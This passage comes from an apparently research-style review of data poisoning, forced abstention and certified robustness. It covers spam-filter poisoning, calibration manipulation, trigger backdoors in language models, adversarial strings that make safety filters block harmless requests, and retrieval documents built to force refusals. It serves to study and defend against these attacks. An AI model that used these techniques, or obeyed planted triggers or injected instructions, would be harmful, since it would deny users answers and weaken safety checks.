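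DIFF2 can also work through poisoned data alone, when the victim fine-tunes a benign diffusion model on data that includes some patterned images. The classifier got 41.5 per cent of triggered images wrong when 0.3 per cent of the data was poisoned, and 74.9 per cent wrong when 1 per cent was poisoned. Searching for suspicious labels might expose the random-label attack but would not help here, because this kind of diffusion model learns from images without labels. Li and colleagues tested this version only on a system that cleans images without certifying its predictions.

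They also tried several defences on such uncertified systems. Pruning the neurons most sensitive to small changes brought the attack's success below 20 per cent only when accuracy on clean images fell below 25 per cent. Another defence uses the diffusion model to turn heavy noise back into images, then checks whether the classifier puts many of them in the same class. This separated models without backdoors well from those with backdoors that had a chosen target class. The results for models without backdoors overlapped with those for backdoors that cause any wrong answer, the kind Li and colleagues used against certification.

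### What the figures reveal about abstention

The average certified radius, certified accuracy and the abstention rate can move independently. Mehra and colleagues count the radius as zero when a prediction is wrong or the certifier abstains, and then average over the test images. At a required radius r, every input has one of three outcomes, so

certified accuracy + certified wrong answers + abstention rate = 100 per cent.

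A low certified accuracy may therefore mean many abstentions or many certified mistakes.

The average radius can be even more misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compare two classifiers on data with two equally common classes. One always predicts the first class. The other gives the right class 90 per cent of the votes on every input. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, they would score as follows:

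| Classifier | Average radius | Certified and correct at 1.0 | Abstains at 1.0 | Certified and correct at 1.5 | Abstains at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first class | 1.9 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% of votes for the right class | 1.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The classifier that ignores its input has the larger average certified radius and never abstains. The useful classifier classifies every input correctly when the required radius is 1.0, but abstains on every input when it is 1.5.

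Sun and colleagues also show that inputs with nearly unanimous votes dominate the average radius. Raising a vote share from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much to the radius as raising it from zero to 76 per cent. Poison could have the opposite effect. If every image's share fell from 99.9 to 99 per cent at σ = 0.25, the average radius would drop by 25 per cent, from about 0.77 to 0.58. This matches the smallest drop that Mehra and colleagues measured, but a system that required a radius of 0.5 would not abstain on any more images.

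Their results show that abstention rose in at least one setting, the digit 8 with Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, if a system requires a radius of 0.7. After poisoning, the average radius was 0.325, so at most 0.325 / 0.7 = 46 per cent of the images can have reached 0.7. But 72 per cent had a correct prediction with a radius above zero. The system would therefore abstain on at least 25 per cent of the images because the radius was too small, even though the prediction was right.

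Without poison, the system would abstain on at most 20 per cent of these images. With 100,000 copies at this noise level, no radius can exceed about 0.95, and about 1 per cent of the images had no radius at all, so the average could be 0.896 only if at least 80 per cent of the images reached 0.7. These percentages are outer limits, so the real increase was probably larger than 5 points.

The published figures for DIFF2 don't allow a similar calculation, because Li and colleagues don't separate abstentions from certified wrong answers. At radius 0.5, the system failed to give a certified right answer on 91.3 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues designed the attack to cause misclassification, and the system without certification mislabelled 81.7 per cent of triggered images, compared with 11.6 per cent with the honest model. Many of the certified system's failures may therefore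 have been wrong answers, which would make DIFF2 mainly an attack on integrity.

Future studies could settle such questions by publishing the full distribution of vote shares, which Sun and colleagues recommend instead of the average radius. If the shares are those of the winning class, whether right or wrong, the abstention rate at any required radius r is the fraction of shares below Φ(r/σ).

### Abstention measured directly

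*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) did count abstentions, but involved no poisoning. The study used language models to recognise attacks in records of network traffic. During training, Li added noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes. When smoothing added noise to every feature, the system abstained on up to 68 per cent of inputs. When it added noise only to the features that had been noisy in training, abstention on the same dataset fell to 8 per cent.

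Li attributes most of the difference in performance to this mismatch between training and certification. How often a smoothed system abstains can therefore depend heavily on how well its training prepared it for the noise, and poisoned data might undermine that preparation. The system took votes from only 200 noisy copies because each copy requires a run of a language model. With so few votes, a class needed just over 60 per cent of them to avoid abstention.

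Researchers don't always let their systems abstain in tests. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports abstentions alongside certified radii, because omitting the abstentions would overstate the guarantee. But when it tests whether smoothing stops attackers from extracting private information, it requires the model to always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the model refused to answer, and that refusal would count as success for an availability attack.

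As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published abstention rates for smoothed classifiers before and after poisoning. Recent work is mostly about how smoothing can limit what a poisoner can do. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) both extend smoothing's guarantees to attackers who change the training data and the input together.

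The missing experiment would add digits with the white patch and random labels to the data for Gaussian augmentation, then count abstentions with and without the patch. At σ = 0.25, the patch changes each pixel of a black corner by four times the standard deviation of the noise, so the network should recognise it in nearly every noisy copy. If the random labels have left the class scores almost equal, the noise will determine the predicted class for each copy, and no class is likely to receive the 97.7 per cent of the votes needed for a radius of 0.5.

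Randomised smoothing counts only which class wins on each noisy copy of an image, not by how much. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that their provably trained networks learned to give triggered images one arbitrary label. If a smoothed network did the same, the vote would be nearly unanimous even if that label won by a tiny margin, as long as the noise rarely changed the winner. The system would then certify a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

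## Poisoning experiments on uncertified systems that can decline

Most systems that decline to answer have no certifier. A classifier may abstain because its confidence is low, a chatbot may refuse because its developers trained it to turn down certain requests, and a service may block a request because a separate filter flagged it. Researchers have manipulated all three. Their experiments show how an attacker can cause refusals, but not whether an attacker could make a proof fail, because they don't test certifiers. They also cover language models and kinds of attacker that the certifier experiments left out.

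### Spam filters that answer "unsure"

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They attacked SpamBayes, which scores each message from 0 to 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, unsure up to 0.9 and spam above that. An "unsure" label is in effect an abstention, because the user has to sort the message. A filter that labelled everything unsure would save its user no time.

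The filter retrains on incoming mail, as in the example from Barreno and colleagues. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls only the body of each message and that the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam. Their main attack fills each message with a whole dictionary. SpamBayes scores each word by

spam share / (spam share + legitimate share),

where the two shares are the fractions of spam and of legitimate messages that contain the word. The filter then smooths these scores and combines those of up to 150 telling words in the message.

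In this invented example, the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. "Meeting" occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam ones, and "geology" in 20 and 2, so both words score 0.09. The attacker then sends 101 dictionary messages, which raise the score for "meeting" to 0.23 and the score for "geology" to 0.83. The attack does most of its damage through rarer words, because too few legitimate messages contain them to outweigh the poison.

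The experiment added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, so the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the messages. With a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups, the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues don't say whether this figure includes messages labelled unsure. The attacker's share of the words was much larger than 1 per cent, because each attack message was very long. At 2 per cent of the messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1 per cent it must have supplied about three quarters of the words in the training data.

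A second attack blocks one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words and sends spam containing them. When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words and added 300 such messages to a mailbox of 5,000, the attack changed the label of 60 per cent of the targets, though only 20 were tested.

Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. One trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if it lowers the filter's accuracy on other mail too much. It caught every dictionary message in a small test and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not recognise the messages that targeted a single bid, because their effect may not show until the bid arrives. A hidden trigger would probably escape detection too, because the mail used for checking would not contain it.

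The other defence adjusts the two thresholds to fit the scores after training. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the messages. The defence prevented wrong labels by abstaining, which left users to sort the spam themselves.

### An owner who abuses abstention

*Confidential Guardian*, by Rabanser and colleagues, describes an attack by the model's owner. Their example is a lender that wants to turn certain applicants away without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model uncertain about these people, so the system abstains and sends them into a complicated review that many will abandon, and regulators see fewer rejections. The lender doesn't need poisoned data or a trigger, because it controls the training and can pick its targets by features such as age or occupation.

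The system abstains whenever the highest class probability falls below a threshold. The attack, called Mirage, starts with an honestly trained model and fine-tunes it with a loss that depends on whether an input x lies in the region that the owner has chosen:

loss = cross-entropy, if x is outside the region;
loss = KL(f(x) ‖ t), if x is inside it.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The model's class probabilities are f(x), and t is the target the owner wants them to match. With C classes, t gives the right class a probability of b + (1 − b)/C and every other class (1 − b)/C. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the gap in t between the right class's probability and that of each other class.

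With 20 classes and b = 0.15, the right class has a target probability of 19.25 per cent and every other class 4.25 per cent. The model still predicts the right class, but a system that requires 50 per cent confidence would abstain. At b = 0, the target is the same for every class, so training no longer favours the right one. In a test on photographs with b = 0, accuracy inside the region fell from 92 to 6 per cent, which an ordinary accuracy check would reveal.

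Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on artificial data and four public datasets. In CIFAR-100, they targeted willows within the group of trees. In UTKFace, a set of face images used to predict age, they targeted white men. In Credit, they targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, and in Adult, they targeted married people in professional jobs.

| Data | Share of data in the region | Accuracy in the region, before → after | Average calibration error, before → after | Error at the targeted confidence |
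|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 5.3% | 100% → 100% | 3.3 → 9.1 points | 37.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58.5 |
| UTKFace | 22.9% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 6.7 → 17.3 | 32.9 |
| Credit | 2.2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Adult | 8.4% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9.2 |

Accuracy barely changed, so an audit of accuracy would miss the attack. The attack shows up in the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 60 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent confident. Mirage aims for 60 per cent confidence on the Credit applicants, but the model classifies 94 per cent of them correctly. Rabanser and colleagues report confidence and calibration, but not how often a system with a given threshold would abstain.

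### Proving that the uncertainty is genuine

A regulator could measure calibration directly if the lender handed over its model, but lenders want to keep their models secret. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party proves a statement to another without revealing anything else. The auditor supplies a reference dataset with known answers, and the check then works as follows:

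1. The institution commits to its model, which prevents it from substituting another one during the audit.
2. It proves that its class probabilities for the reference data really came from that model.
3. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and adds up the confidence and the number of correct answers in each bin, all in encrypted form.
4. It proves whether the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

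The false uncertainty is in the model's weights, so it would not be enough to prove only that the institution ran its model correctly. Rabanser and colleagues prove that anyone can extend a network with neurons that detect inputs in a chosen region and add constants to their class scores, while leaving the scores of all other inputs unchanged. In the earlier example with scores of 2.5, 1.1 and −0.2, the top class has a probability of 76 per cent. Adding 0, 1.3 and 2.6 changes the scores to 2.5, 2.4 and 2.4, which keeps the same top class but cuts its probability to 36 per cent.

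The check can find a targeted region only if the reference data cover it. In the experiments, detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed data from that region. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a small group must therefore collect enough examples of that group. The institution could supply the data more cheaply, but it could leave out the people it has targeted.

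A failed check also doesn't prove bad intent, since honest models are often poorly calibrated. This makes the limit hard to choose. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, suggest tolerating 1 to 3 points of average error. At a limit of 3 points, the manipulated Credit and Adult models would pass, while the honest models for the other three datasets would fail. Checking each bin separately should work better, because the manipulated models were at least 9 points off at the targeted confidence. The auditor would still need to know how large single-bin errors normally are for that kind of data.

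The attack can probably be made harder to detect than the CIFAR-100 result suggests. Willows are 1 per cent of the images, and changing the confidence of 1 per cent of predictions can raise the average error by at most 2 points, 1 for the bins they leave and 1 for the bins they join. The error rose by 11.6 points, so the fine-tuning must also have changed the model's confidence on other images. An owner who avoided this would raise the average error less.

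Running time and communication are another limit. The proof took 0.42 seconds per person on the Credit data, or about an hour for the 9,000 people in the reference set. For UTKFace, the estimate was 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. Checking all 4,741 reference images one after another would take 18 days and about 6 terabytes of communication.

### Trigger phrases in language models

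Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many web documents an attacker would need to plant a trigger that makes a model output gibberish. Like a refusal, gibberish leaves the user without a useful answer.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and ran each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

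A backdoor counted as working if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed coherent. Success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

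If that pattern continues, larger training sets will give no protection, because they offer more places to hide the same 250 documents. However, the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones for low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the trigger survives post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the output from English to German.

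Earlier work gives some evidence that such triggers can survive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used poisoned documents that imitate chats in which the assistant answers the trigger with random characters. It tested the models after post-training. According to Souly and colleagues, it found that gibberish backdoors persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters when 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

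An attacker can also teach a model to refuse. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, did this by fine-tuning two commercial models through OpenAI's public service. Their simplest poison paired harmless requests with an apology and a refusal. The backdoor version added a trigger to the refused requests and included similar requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers. The trigger was "Please answer the question following the instruction", which would not look suspicious in a prompt.

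| Model | Harmless requests refused after 10 examples, no trigger | Refused after 20 examples, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 12.5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher refusal rates to the trigger, but the backdoor attack also used twice as many examples. They suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons better, but they didn't test this. Their main results don't show how often the backdoored models refused harmless requests without the trigger, so it's unclear how stealthy the attack is. Both models are several generations old.

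The same kind of poisoning can remove refusals as well as cause them. Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to implant a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model refuse requests, among other planted behaviours. The triggers range from an inserted word or sentence to a way of phrasing the request. As a defence, the developer adds specially made examples to the training data, which is itself a form of poisoning. The paper reports that examples amounting to 1 per cent of the data brought the attack's success close to zero for every type of trigger tested.

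### Planted text that sets off a safety filter

Many services screen requests with a separate model such as Llama Guard, which labels each conversation safe or unsafe. After a false alarm, the user gets no answer, or a worse one if the service switches to a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause false alarms without modifying the screening model, by planting a short string in the user's prompt template, the fixed text that an app adds to every request. The attacker might exploit a flaw in the app or offer a doctored template for download.

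An attacker who has the filter's weights can search for such a string with a program that starts from an openly harmful prompt the filter already blocks. At each step, the program swaps tokens for others that make the label "unsafe" more likely and deletes tokens that matter little. It favours short strings that no longer resemble the original in meaning. The result is usually nonsense with traces of alarming words.

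Strings of ordinary English words, averaging 30 characters, made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4 per cent of harmless requests. Banning a list of toxic words hardly helped, since slightly longer strings still made it block 97.6 per cent. Newer versions of the filter did worse. Under attack, the first Llama Guard blocked 72 per cent of requests and the third blocked 92 per cent, averaged over the six settings in which one string had to work on every kind of task.

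The attack is weaker when the attacker can only observe the system's responses. In that setting, the string at the end of a request blocked 85 per cent of requests with Llama Guard 3, 53 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 16 per cent with GPT-4o. Strings designed for Llama Guard 3 also blocked 66 per cent of requests with the closely related Llama Guard 2, but under 1 per cent with GPT-4o. An operator who uses a filter with public weights is therefore more vulnerable to the attack.

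Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that other researchers had designed against harmful prompts, one of which makes random changes to the text. Both reduced false alarms under attack. But with these defences in place and no attack, the filter caught fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10 per cent of safe ones.

### Documents that block an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for the texts closest in meaning to a question and gives them to a language model with the question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that someone who can add a single document to the collection can stop the system from answering a chosen question. The attack doesn't change the training data or the user's question. A business might use it to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary.

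A blocking document has two parts. The first is the question itself, which makes the document a close match. The system retrieved the document for more than 97 per cent of the target questions and never for unrelated ones. By default, the system retrieves five documents, and the second part has to make the model decline even though most of the others are genuine.

Shafran and colleagues tried three ways to write the second part. One is a direct order to ignore everything else and refuse, and another has a language model write a suitable text. Their own method starts with 50 exclamation marks and repeats these steps up to 1,000 times:

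1. Pick one of the 50 positions at random.
2. Try 32 random replacements for the token there.
3. Ask the system the target question with each version of the document in the collection.
4. Keep the version whose response is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal, such as a statement that the context does not provide enough information.

The attacker doesn't need to know which models the system uses, but does need the exact question. The search can take about 32,000 edits and queries for one document. If a website re-indexes its documents only once a day, an attacker can't run this search on it directly and would have to prepare the document on a similar system.

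Shafran and colleagues point out that a refusal is hard to recognise as an attack. People can check a false answer against the facts, but a refusal looks normal because language models often decline to answer, citing safety concerns or a lack of information. They also found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests were more vulnerable, partly because the attack exploits their tendency to decline.

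### Which findings could apply to certified systems

The attacks differ in what the attacker controls and in how visible they are on ordinary inputs. The effects in the last column are not directly comparable, because only some of the experiments measured refusals.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison | Ordinary inputs | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary spam | mail that the filter learns from | 1% of messages | visibly affected | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
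| Mirage | the whole model | none | accuracy unchanged, calibration worse | low confidence in the region |
| Gibberish trigger | web documents and the prompt | 250 documents | coherent text | perplexity up by more than 200 |
| Refusal trigger | fine-tuning data and the prompt | 20 examples | no figure in the main results | 77.8% refused by GPT-3.5, 12.5% by GPT-4o |
| False alarms | the prompt template | none | filter unchanged | 97.4% blocked by Llama Guard 3 |
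| Blocking document | one document in the collection | one document, no training data | unrelated questions unaffected | retrieved for over 97% of target questions |

Mirage is the closest to an attack on a certifier, because it shrinks the gap between class scores. How well it would work depends on the certifier's bounds. The Credit target of 60 to 40 per cent leaves a gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41, while the CIFAR-100 target of 19.25 to 4.25 per cent leaves ln(19.25/4.25) = 1.51. If the bounds allow the gap to shrink by 1, the certifier would abstain on the first prediction and certify the second, despite its much lower confidence. An owner who wanted certification to fail could choose a smaller b.

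The zero-knowledge check would carry over less well to certified systems. These can abstain on a confident prediction if the bounds are wide, so a dishonest owner could widen the bounds in a chosen region without changing the model's confidence. The model would pass a calibration audit and still deny service. An auditor would also have to compare abstention rates between groups.

A language model poisoned to refuse learns to produce the refusal as its answer, whereas a certified classifier poisoned to abstain does so only because a separate certification procedure fails. Certification may not stop a planted refusal. If a filter has learned to robustly label every triggered request "unsafe", a sound certifier will certify that label.

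The finding about a fixed number of poisoned documents could matter most for certified models, if it holds for them. Lorenz and colleagues report the amount of poison as a percentage of the training set, and 0.5 per cent of the MNIST training set was 300 images. If 300 images were also enough for a training set a hundred times as large, an attacker would need to control only 0.005 per cent of it. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of poisoned images fixed, adding more clean ones and measuring how often certification fails on triggered images.

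## Proofs that limit forced abstention

An experiment can test only the triggers and poisoned data that a researcher has thought of. To rule out forced abstention in general, an operator needs a proof that covers every attack the attacker is assumed to be capable of.

### What the proof would have to show

Let 𝒟 be the collection of training sets that the attacker could produce, for example by adding up to 300 images to the clean data. Let V be the collection of allowed triggers, including no trigger at all. The worst-case abstention rate is

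A = the largest share of inputs on which the system abstains, over every training set in 𝒟 and every trigger in V.

An abstention guarantee is a proof that A stays below a stated limit, such as 5 per cent.

The usual guarantee against poisoning is that, whatever the attacker does within the stated limits, the system returns either the answer it would have given after clean training or ⊥. A system that abstained on every input would satisfy this guarantee, with A at 100 per cent.

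Such a defence can even give the attacker a new way to cause abstention. An answer's tolerance is the largest number of poisoned samples that provably can't change it. For example, a system might answer only if the tolerance is at least 20. If an answer has a tolerance of exactly 20 after clean training, a single poisoned sample can lower it to 19, and the system then abstains although the answer hasn't changed.

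This is a degradation attack on the training data, and spare tolerance prevents it, just as certifying to 2ε does for changes to the input. If ρ poisoned samples lower the tolerance by at most ρ, a system that requires a tolerance of r keeps answering wherever the clean tolerance was at least r + ρ. For inputs without a trigger, therefore,

A ≤ share of inputs with a clean tolerance below r + ρ.

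### Voting among models that share no data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence whose tolerance is easy to count:

1. Split the training data into k partitions. For images, add up the pixel values and use the remainder after division by k. A sample's partition depends only on the sample itself, so poison can't move other samples around.
2. Train one classifier on each partition, with the samples sorted and the random seed fixed, so that the same data always produce the same model.
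3. Let the k classifiers vote on each input. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower number.

An added or removed sample changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. An altered sample counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different partition. If the winning class c has n_c votes, its tolerance is

(n_c − the largest value of n_c′ + b) / 2, rounded down,

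where c′ runs over the other classes, and b is 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 if it would not. The division by 2 is needed because one changed vote can leave the winner and go to its rival.

In this invented example, 80 partitions vote between two classes. The right class leads by 60 to 20 and wins ties, and each poisoned sample corrupts one partition. The system answers only if the leading class would still win if five more partitions were corrupted.

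| Corrupted partitions | Votes for the right class | Votes for the rival | Tolerance of the leader | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | right answer |
| 15 | 45 | 35 | 5 | right answer |
| 16 | 44 | 36 | 4 | abstains |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | abstains |
| 25 | 35 | 45 | 4 | abstains |
| 26 | 34 | 46 | 5 | wrong answer |

Without the requirement, the system would give the right answer with up to 20 corrupted partitions and the wrong one from 21. With the requirement, the first wrong answer comes at 26, but the system abstains when 16 to 25 partitions are corrupted. In general, a requirement of r guarantees an answer with up to 20 − r corrupted partitions and prevents wrong answers with up to 20 + r, so raising r by one reduces availability and increases integrity by one partition each.

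On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. If a system required a tolerance of 200, an attacker who added 300 images could therefore make it abstain on at most half of the untriggered images. This limit is weak, but it holds for every possible set of 300 added images. Lorenz and colleagues needed no more than 300 images to plant the white patch.

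The method tolerates far less poison on harder data. For half of the test images, it could certify against 20 changes on traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign data contain about 1,000 images for each of 43 classes. The 1 per cent of poison that Lorenz and colleagues added to those data was therefore around 400 images, about twenty times the number of changes the method could certify against.

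Levine and Feizi can certify predictions against more changes if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images but use labels only from its own partition. The certificates covered more than 600 changed labels for half of the MNIST test images and 176 for half of the traffic signs. This version doesn't cover the random-label attack, which adds new images.

Applying the vote to a backdoor requires counting votes on the triggered input t(x). The theorem holds for t(x) as for any other input, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the tolerance at t(x) in advance. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) states that partitioning methods can't reason about backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) claims that these methods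 do protect against backdoors, assuming the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

Under the slightly stronger assumption that the trigger doesn't change any clean model's vote, the operator can bound the abstention rate on triggered inputs without knowing the trigger. Only models trained on corrupted partitions can vote differently on x and t(x), so the tolerance at t(x) is at most ρ lower than at x. The operator can measure the tolerance on clean test inputs using the trained ensemble, even if its training data was poisoned. The abstention rate on triggered inputs is at most the share of these test inputs with a tolerance below r + ρ.

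If the trigger does affect clean models, the margin shrinks before any poison takes effect. If it makes five of the 60 models in the example switch sides, the vote becomes 55 to 25, the tolerance is 15, and the system abstains once 11 partitions are corrupted instead of 16. The white patch barely affected certification on Lorenz and colleagues' unpoisoned models, but each of those models had trained on 60,000 digits. A tolerance of 500 requires at least 1,000 partitions, which leaves each model at most 60 digits on average.

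The vote proves that poison didn't change the answer, but it doesn't rule out that a small change to the input would. An operator could combine it with the earlier rule for certified ensembles, which compares certified votes for the winner with all uncertified votes plus certified votes for any one rival. Suppose 80 of 100 models certify the winner, 10 certify one rival and 10 fail to certify any answer. The margin is 80 − (10 + 10) = 60. Each corrupted partition can lower it by at most 2, so the ensemble still issues a certificate with 29 corrupted partitions. This would directly limit the attack by Lorenz and colleagues if models trained on so little data could produce enough certificates.

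Sosnin and colleagues object that partition voting can require thousands of models and far more data than a single classifier. Later schemes such as Finite Aggregation, introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), use data more efficiently by reusing each sample in several models. However, better voting may bring little further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper bound on how much poison any defence can survive. If the conjecture is true, partition voting already comes within a constant factor of that bound when its models need as little data as possible to learn.

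### Bounding every model that training could produce

Sosnin and colleagues analyse ordinary training instead of replacing it. For every parameter of a network, they compute a range that contains its final value, whichever of the allowed datasets the attacker chose:

1. Start each parameter's range at its initial value, with no width.
2. For each batch of training data, bound the gradient over all parameter values in the current ranges and all allowed changes to each sample.
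3. For each parameter, assume that the attacker changed the n samples that move it furthest, and update both ends of its range.
4. After training, pass an input through the network with ranges in place of weights, and compare the score intervals as in interval bound propagation.

The developer's trained model lies within these ranges, so it predicts the certified class whatever the poison was. The ranges are usually much too wide, though, because step 3 chooses the worst n samples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The method also allows n poisoned samples in every batch, not n in total. If the attacker can add arbitrary samples, the developer must also clip the gradients to cap each sample's influence.

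Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a small network that separates normal from abnormal eye scans. They assumed that the attacker could tamper with scans of one rare condition, which made up half of each batch of 6,000. About 600 wrong labels per batch reduced the guaranteed accuracy to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned a larger network that predicts steering angles, and bounded its squared error under poisoned labels. On MNIST with changed labels, their method never certified more than partition voting, but it needs only one model and typically less than twice the normal training time.

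Sosnin and colleagues bound the training loss and the share of unsafe predictions, both with and without a trigger in the inputs. They use the loss for what they call denial of service, meaning a model that fails to learn. None of these quantities measures abstention. Their triggers must also be small. In the eye-scan test, changes of 0.009 per pixel brought guaranteed accuracy below 50 per cent even without poison, whereas the white patch can change a pixel by 1.

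*FullCert*, by Lorenz and colleagues, uses similar ranges and also covers changes to the test input. It assumes the attacker can change every training image, but only slightly at each pixel, and can't add images or change labels. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with changes of up to 0.0001 in both training and test images. When they trained from scratch, they could guarantee a correct prediction for 60 per cent of the test images. On Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half-circles, the figure was 75 per cent for changes of up to 0.001.

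A joint proof of this kind can limit abstention, although Lorenz and colleagues don't use it that way. If the proof shows that every model that training could produce gives the same class to all inputs within 2ε of x, then for any of those models, an exact or interval-based check at distance ε will succeed on every input within ε of x. For the digits, a system with a run-time check at 0.00005 would therefore abstain on at most 40 per cent of inputs, under any allowed poisoning and any input change of up to 0.00005.

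These distances are too small to matter in practice. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale. The white patch exceeds the limit on the input, and the added images with random labels break the limits on the training data. A developer who already has the trained model can run the check at 2ε on that model alone, which is faster and gives tighter bounds. The joint proof is more useful to someone who must guarantee a limit before training, or whose model keeps retraining on new data.

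The ranges grow partly because interval arithmetic ignores the connection between a parameter and its gradient. Suppose a parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, its gradient equals θ, and each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient. The new value is 0.9θ, which lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic treats θ and the gradient as unrelated and returns −1.1 to 1.1. The computed range grows even though the true range shrinks, and over many steps this growth can make the bounds useless.

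*MIBP-Cert*, the later method by Lorenz and colleagues, avoids this by treating each training step as an exact optimisation problem. It solves two problems per parameter to find the smallest and largest values the parameter could have after the step, then carries only those ranges into the next step. The table gives the share of Two-Moons test points for which each method could guarantee the right class.

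| Largest change to each training feature | Sosnin and colleagues | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The exact steps help most when the attacker can change more, but they are slow. Going from 102 to 152 parameters raised the time for one pass through the training data from 4.8 to 27.7 seconds. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and a single layer of 20 neurons would have more than 15,000 parameters. MIBP-Cert also covers only the training data, so it would have to be extended to handle triggers.

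Lorenz and colleagues mention abstention as a property their method could verify, but their experiments verify only correctness. One experiment does limit abstention in a narrow sense. They trained a model on a health survey of 714 older adults and let each missing answer take any valid value. The system could still make a prediction for 95.8 per cent of the test responses and abstained on the other 4.2 per cent, or about three of 71.

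An attacker who controlled the values of the missing answers couldn't change that rate, because the certifier already accounts for every value they could have. With changes of up to ε, the certifier instead starts from the values it received, which the attacker can influence. The fixed rate depends on knowing which entries are suspect, and an attacker who could choose which answers went missing might still raise it.

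The most direct successor is *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), which encodes all of training as a single optimisation problem, for a fixed starting point and data order. It claims the first sound and complete verification of robustness to attacks on training. A complete method would remove abstentions caused only by loose bounds. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework of Sosnin and colleagues to differential privacy and to unlearning, which means removing particular data from a trained model.

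### Random noise in the training data

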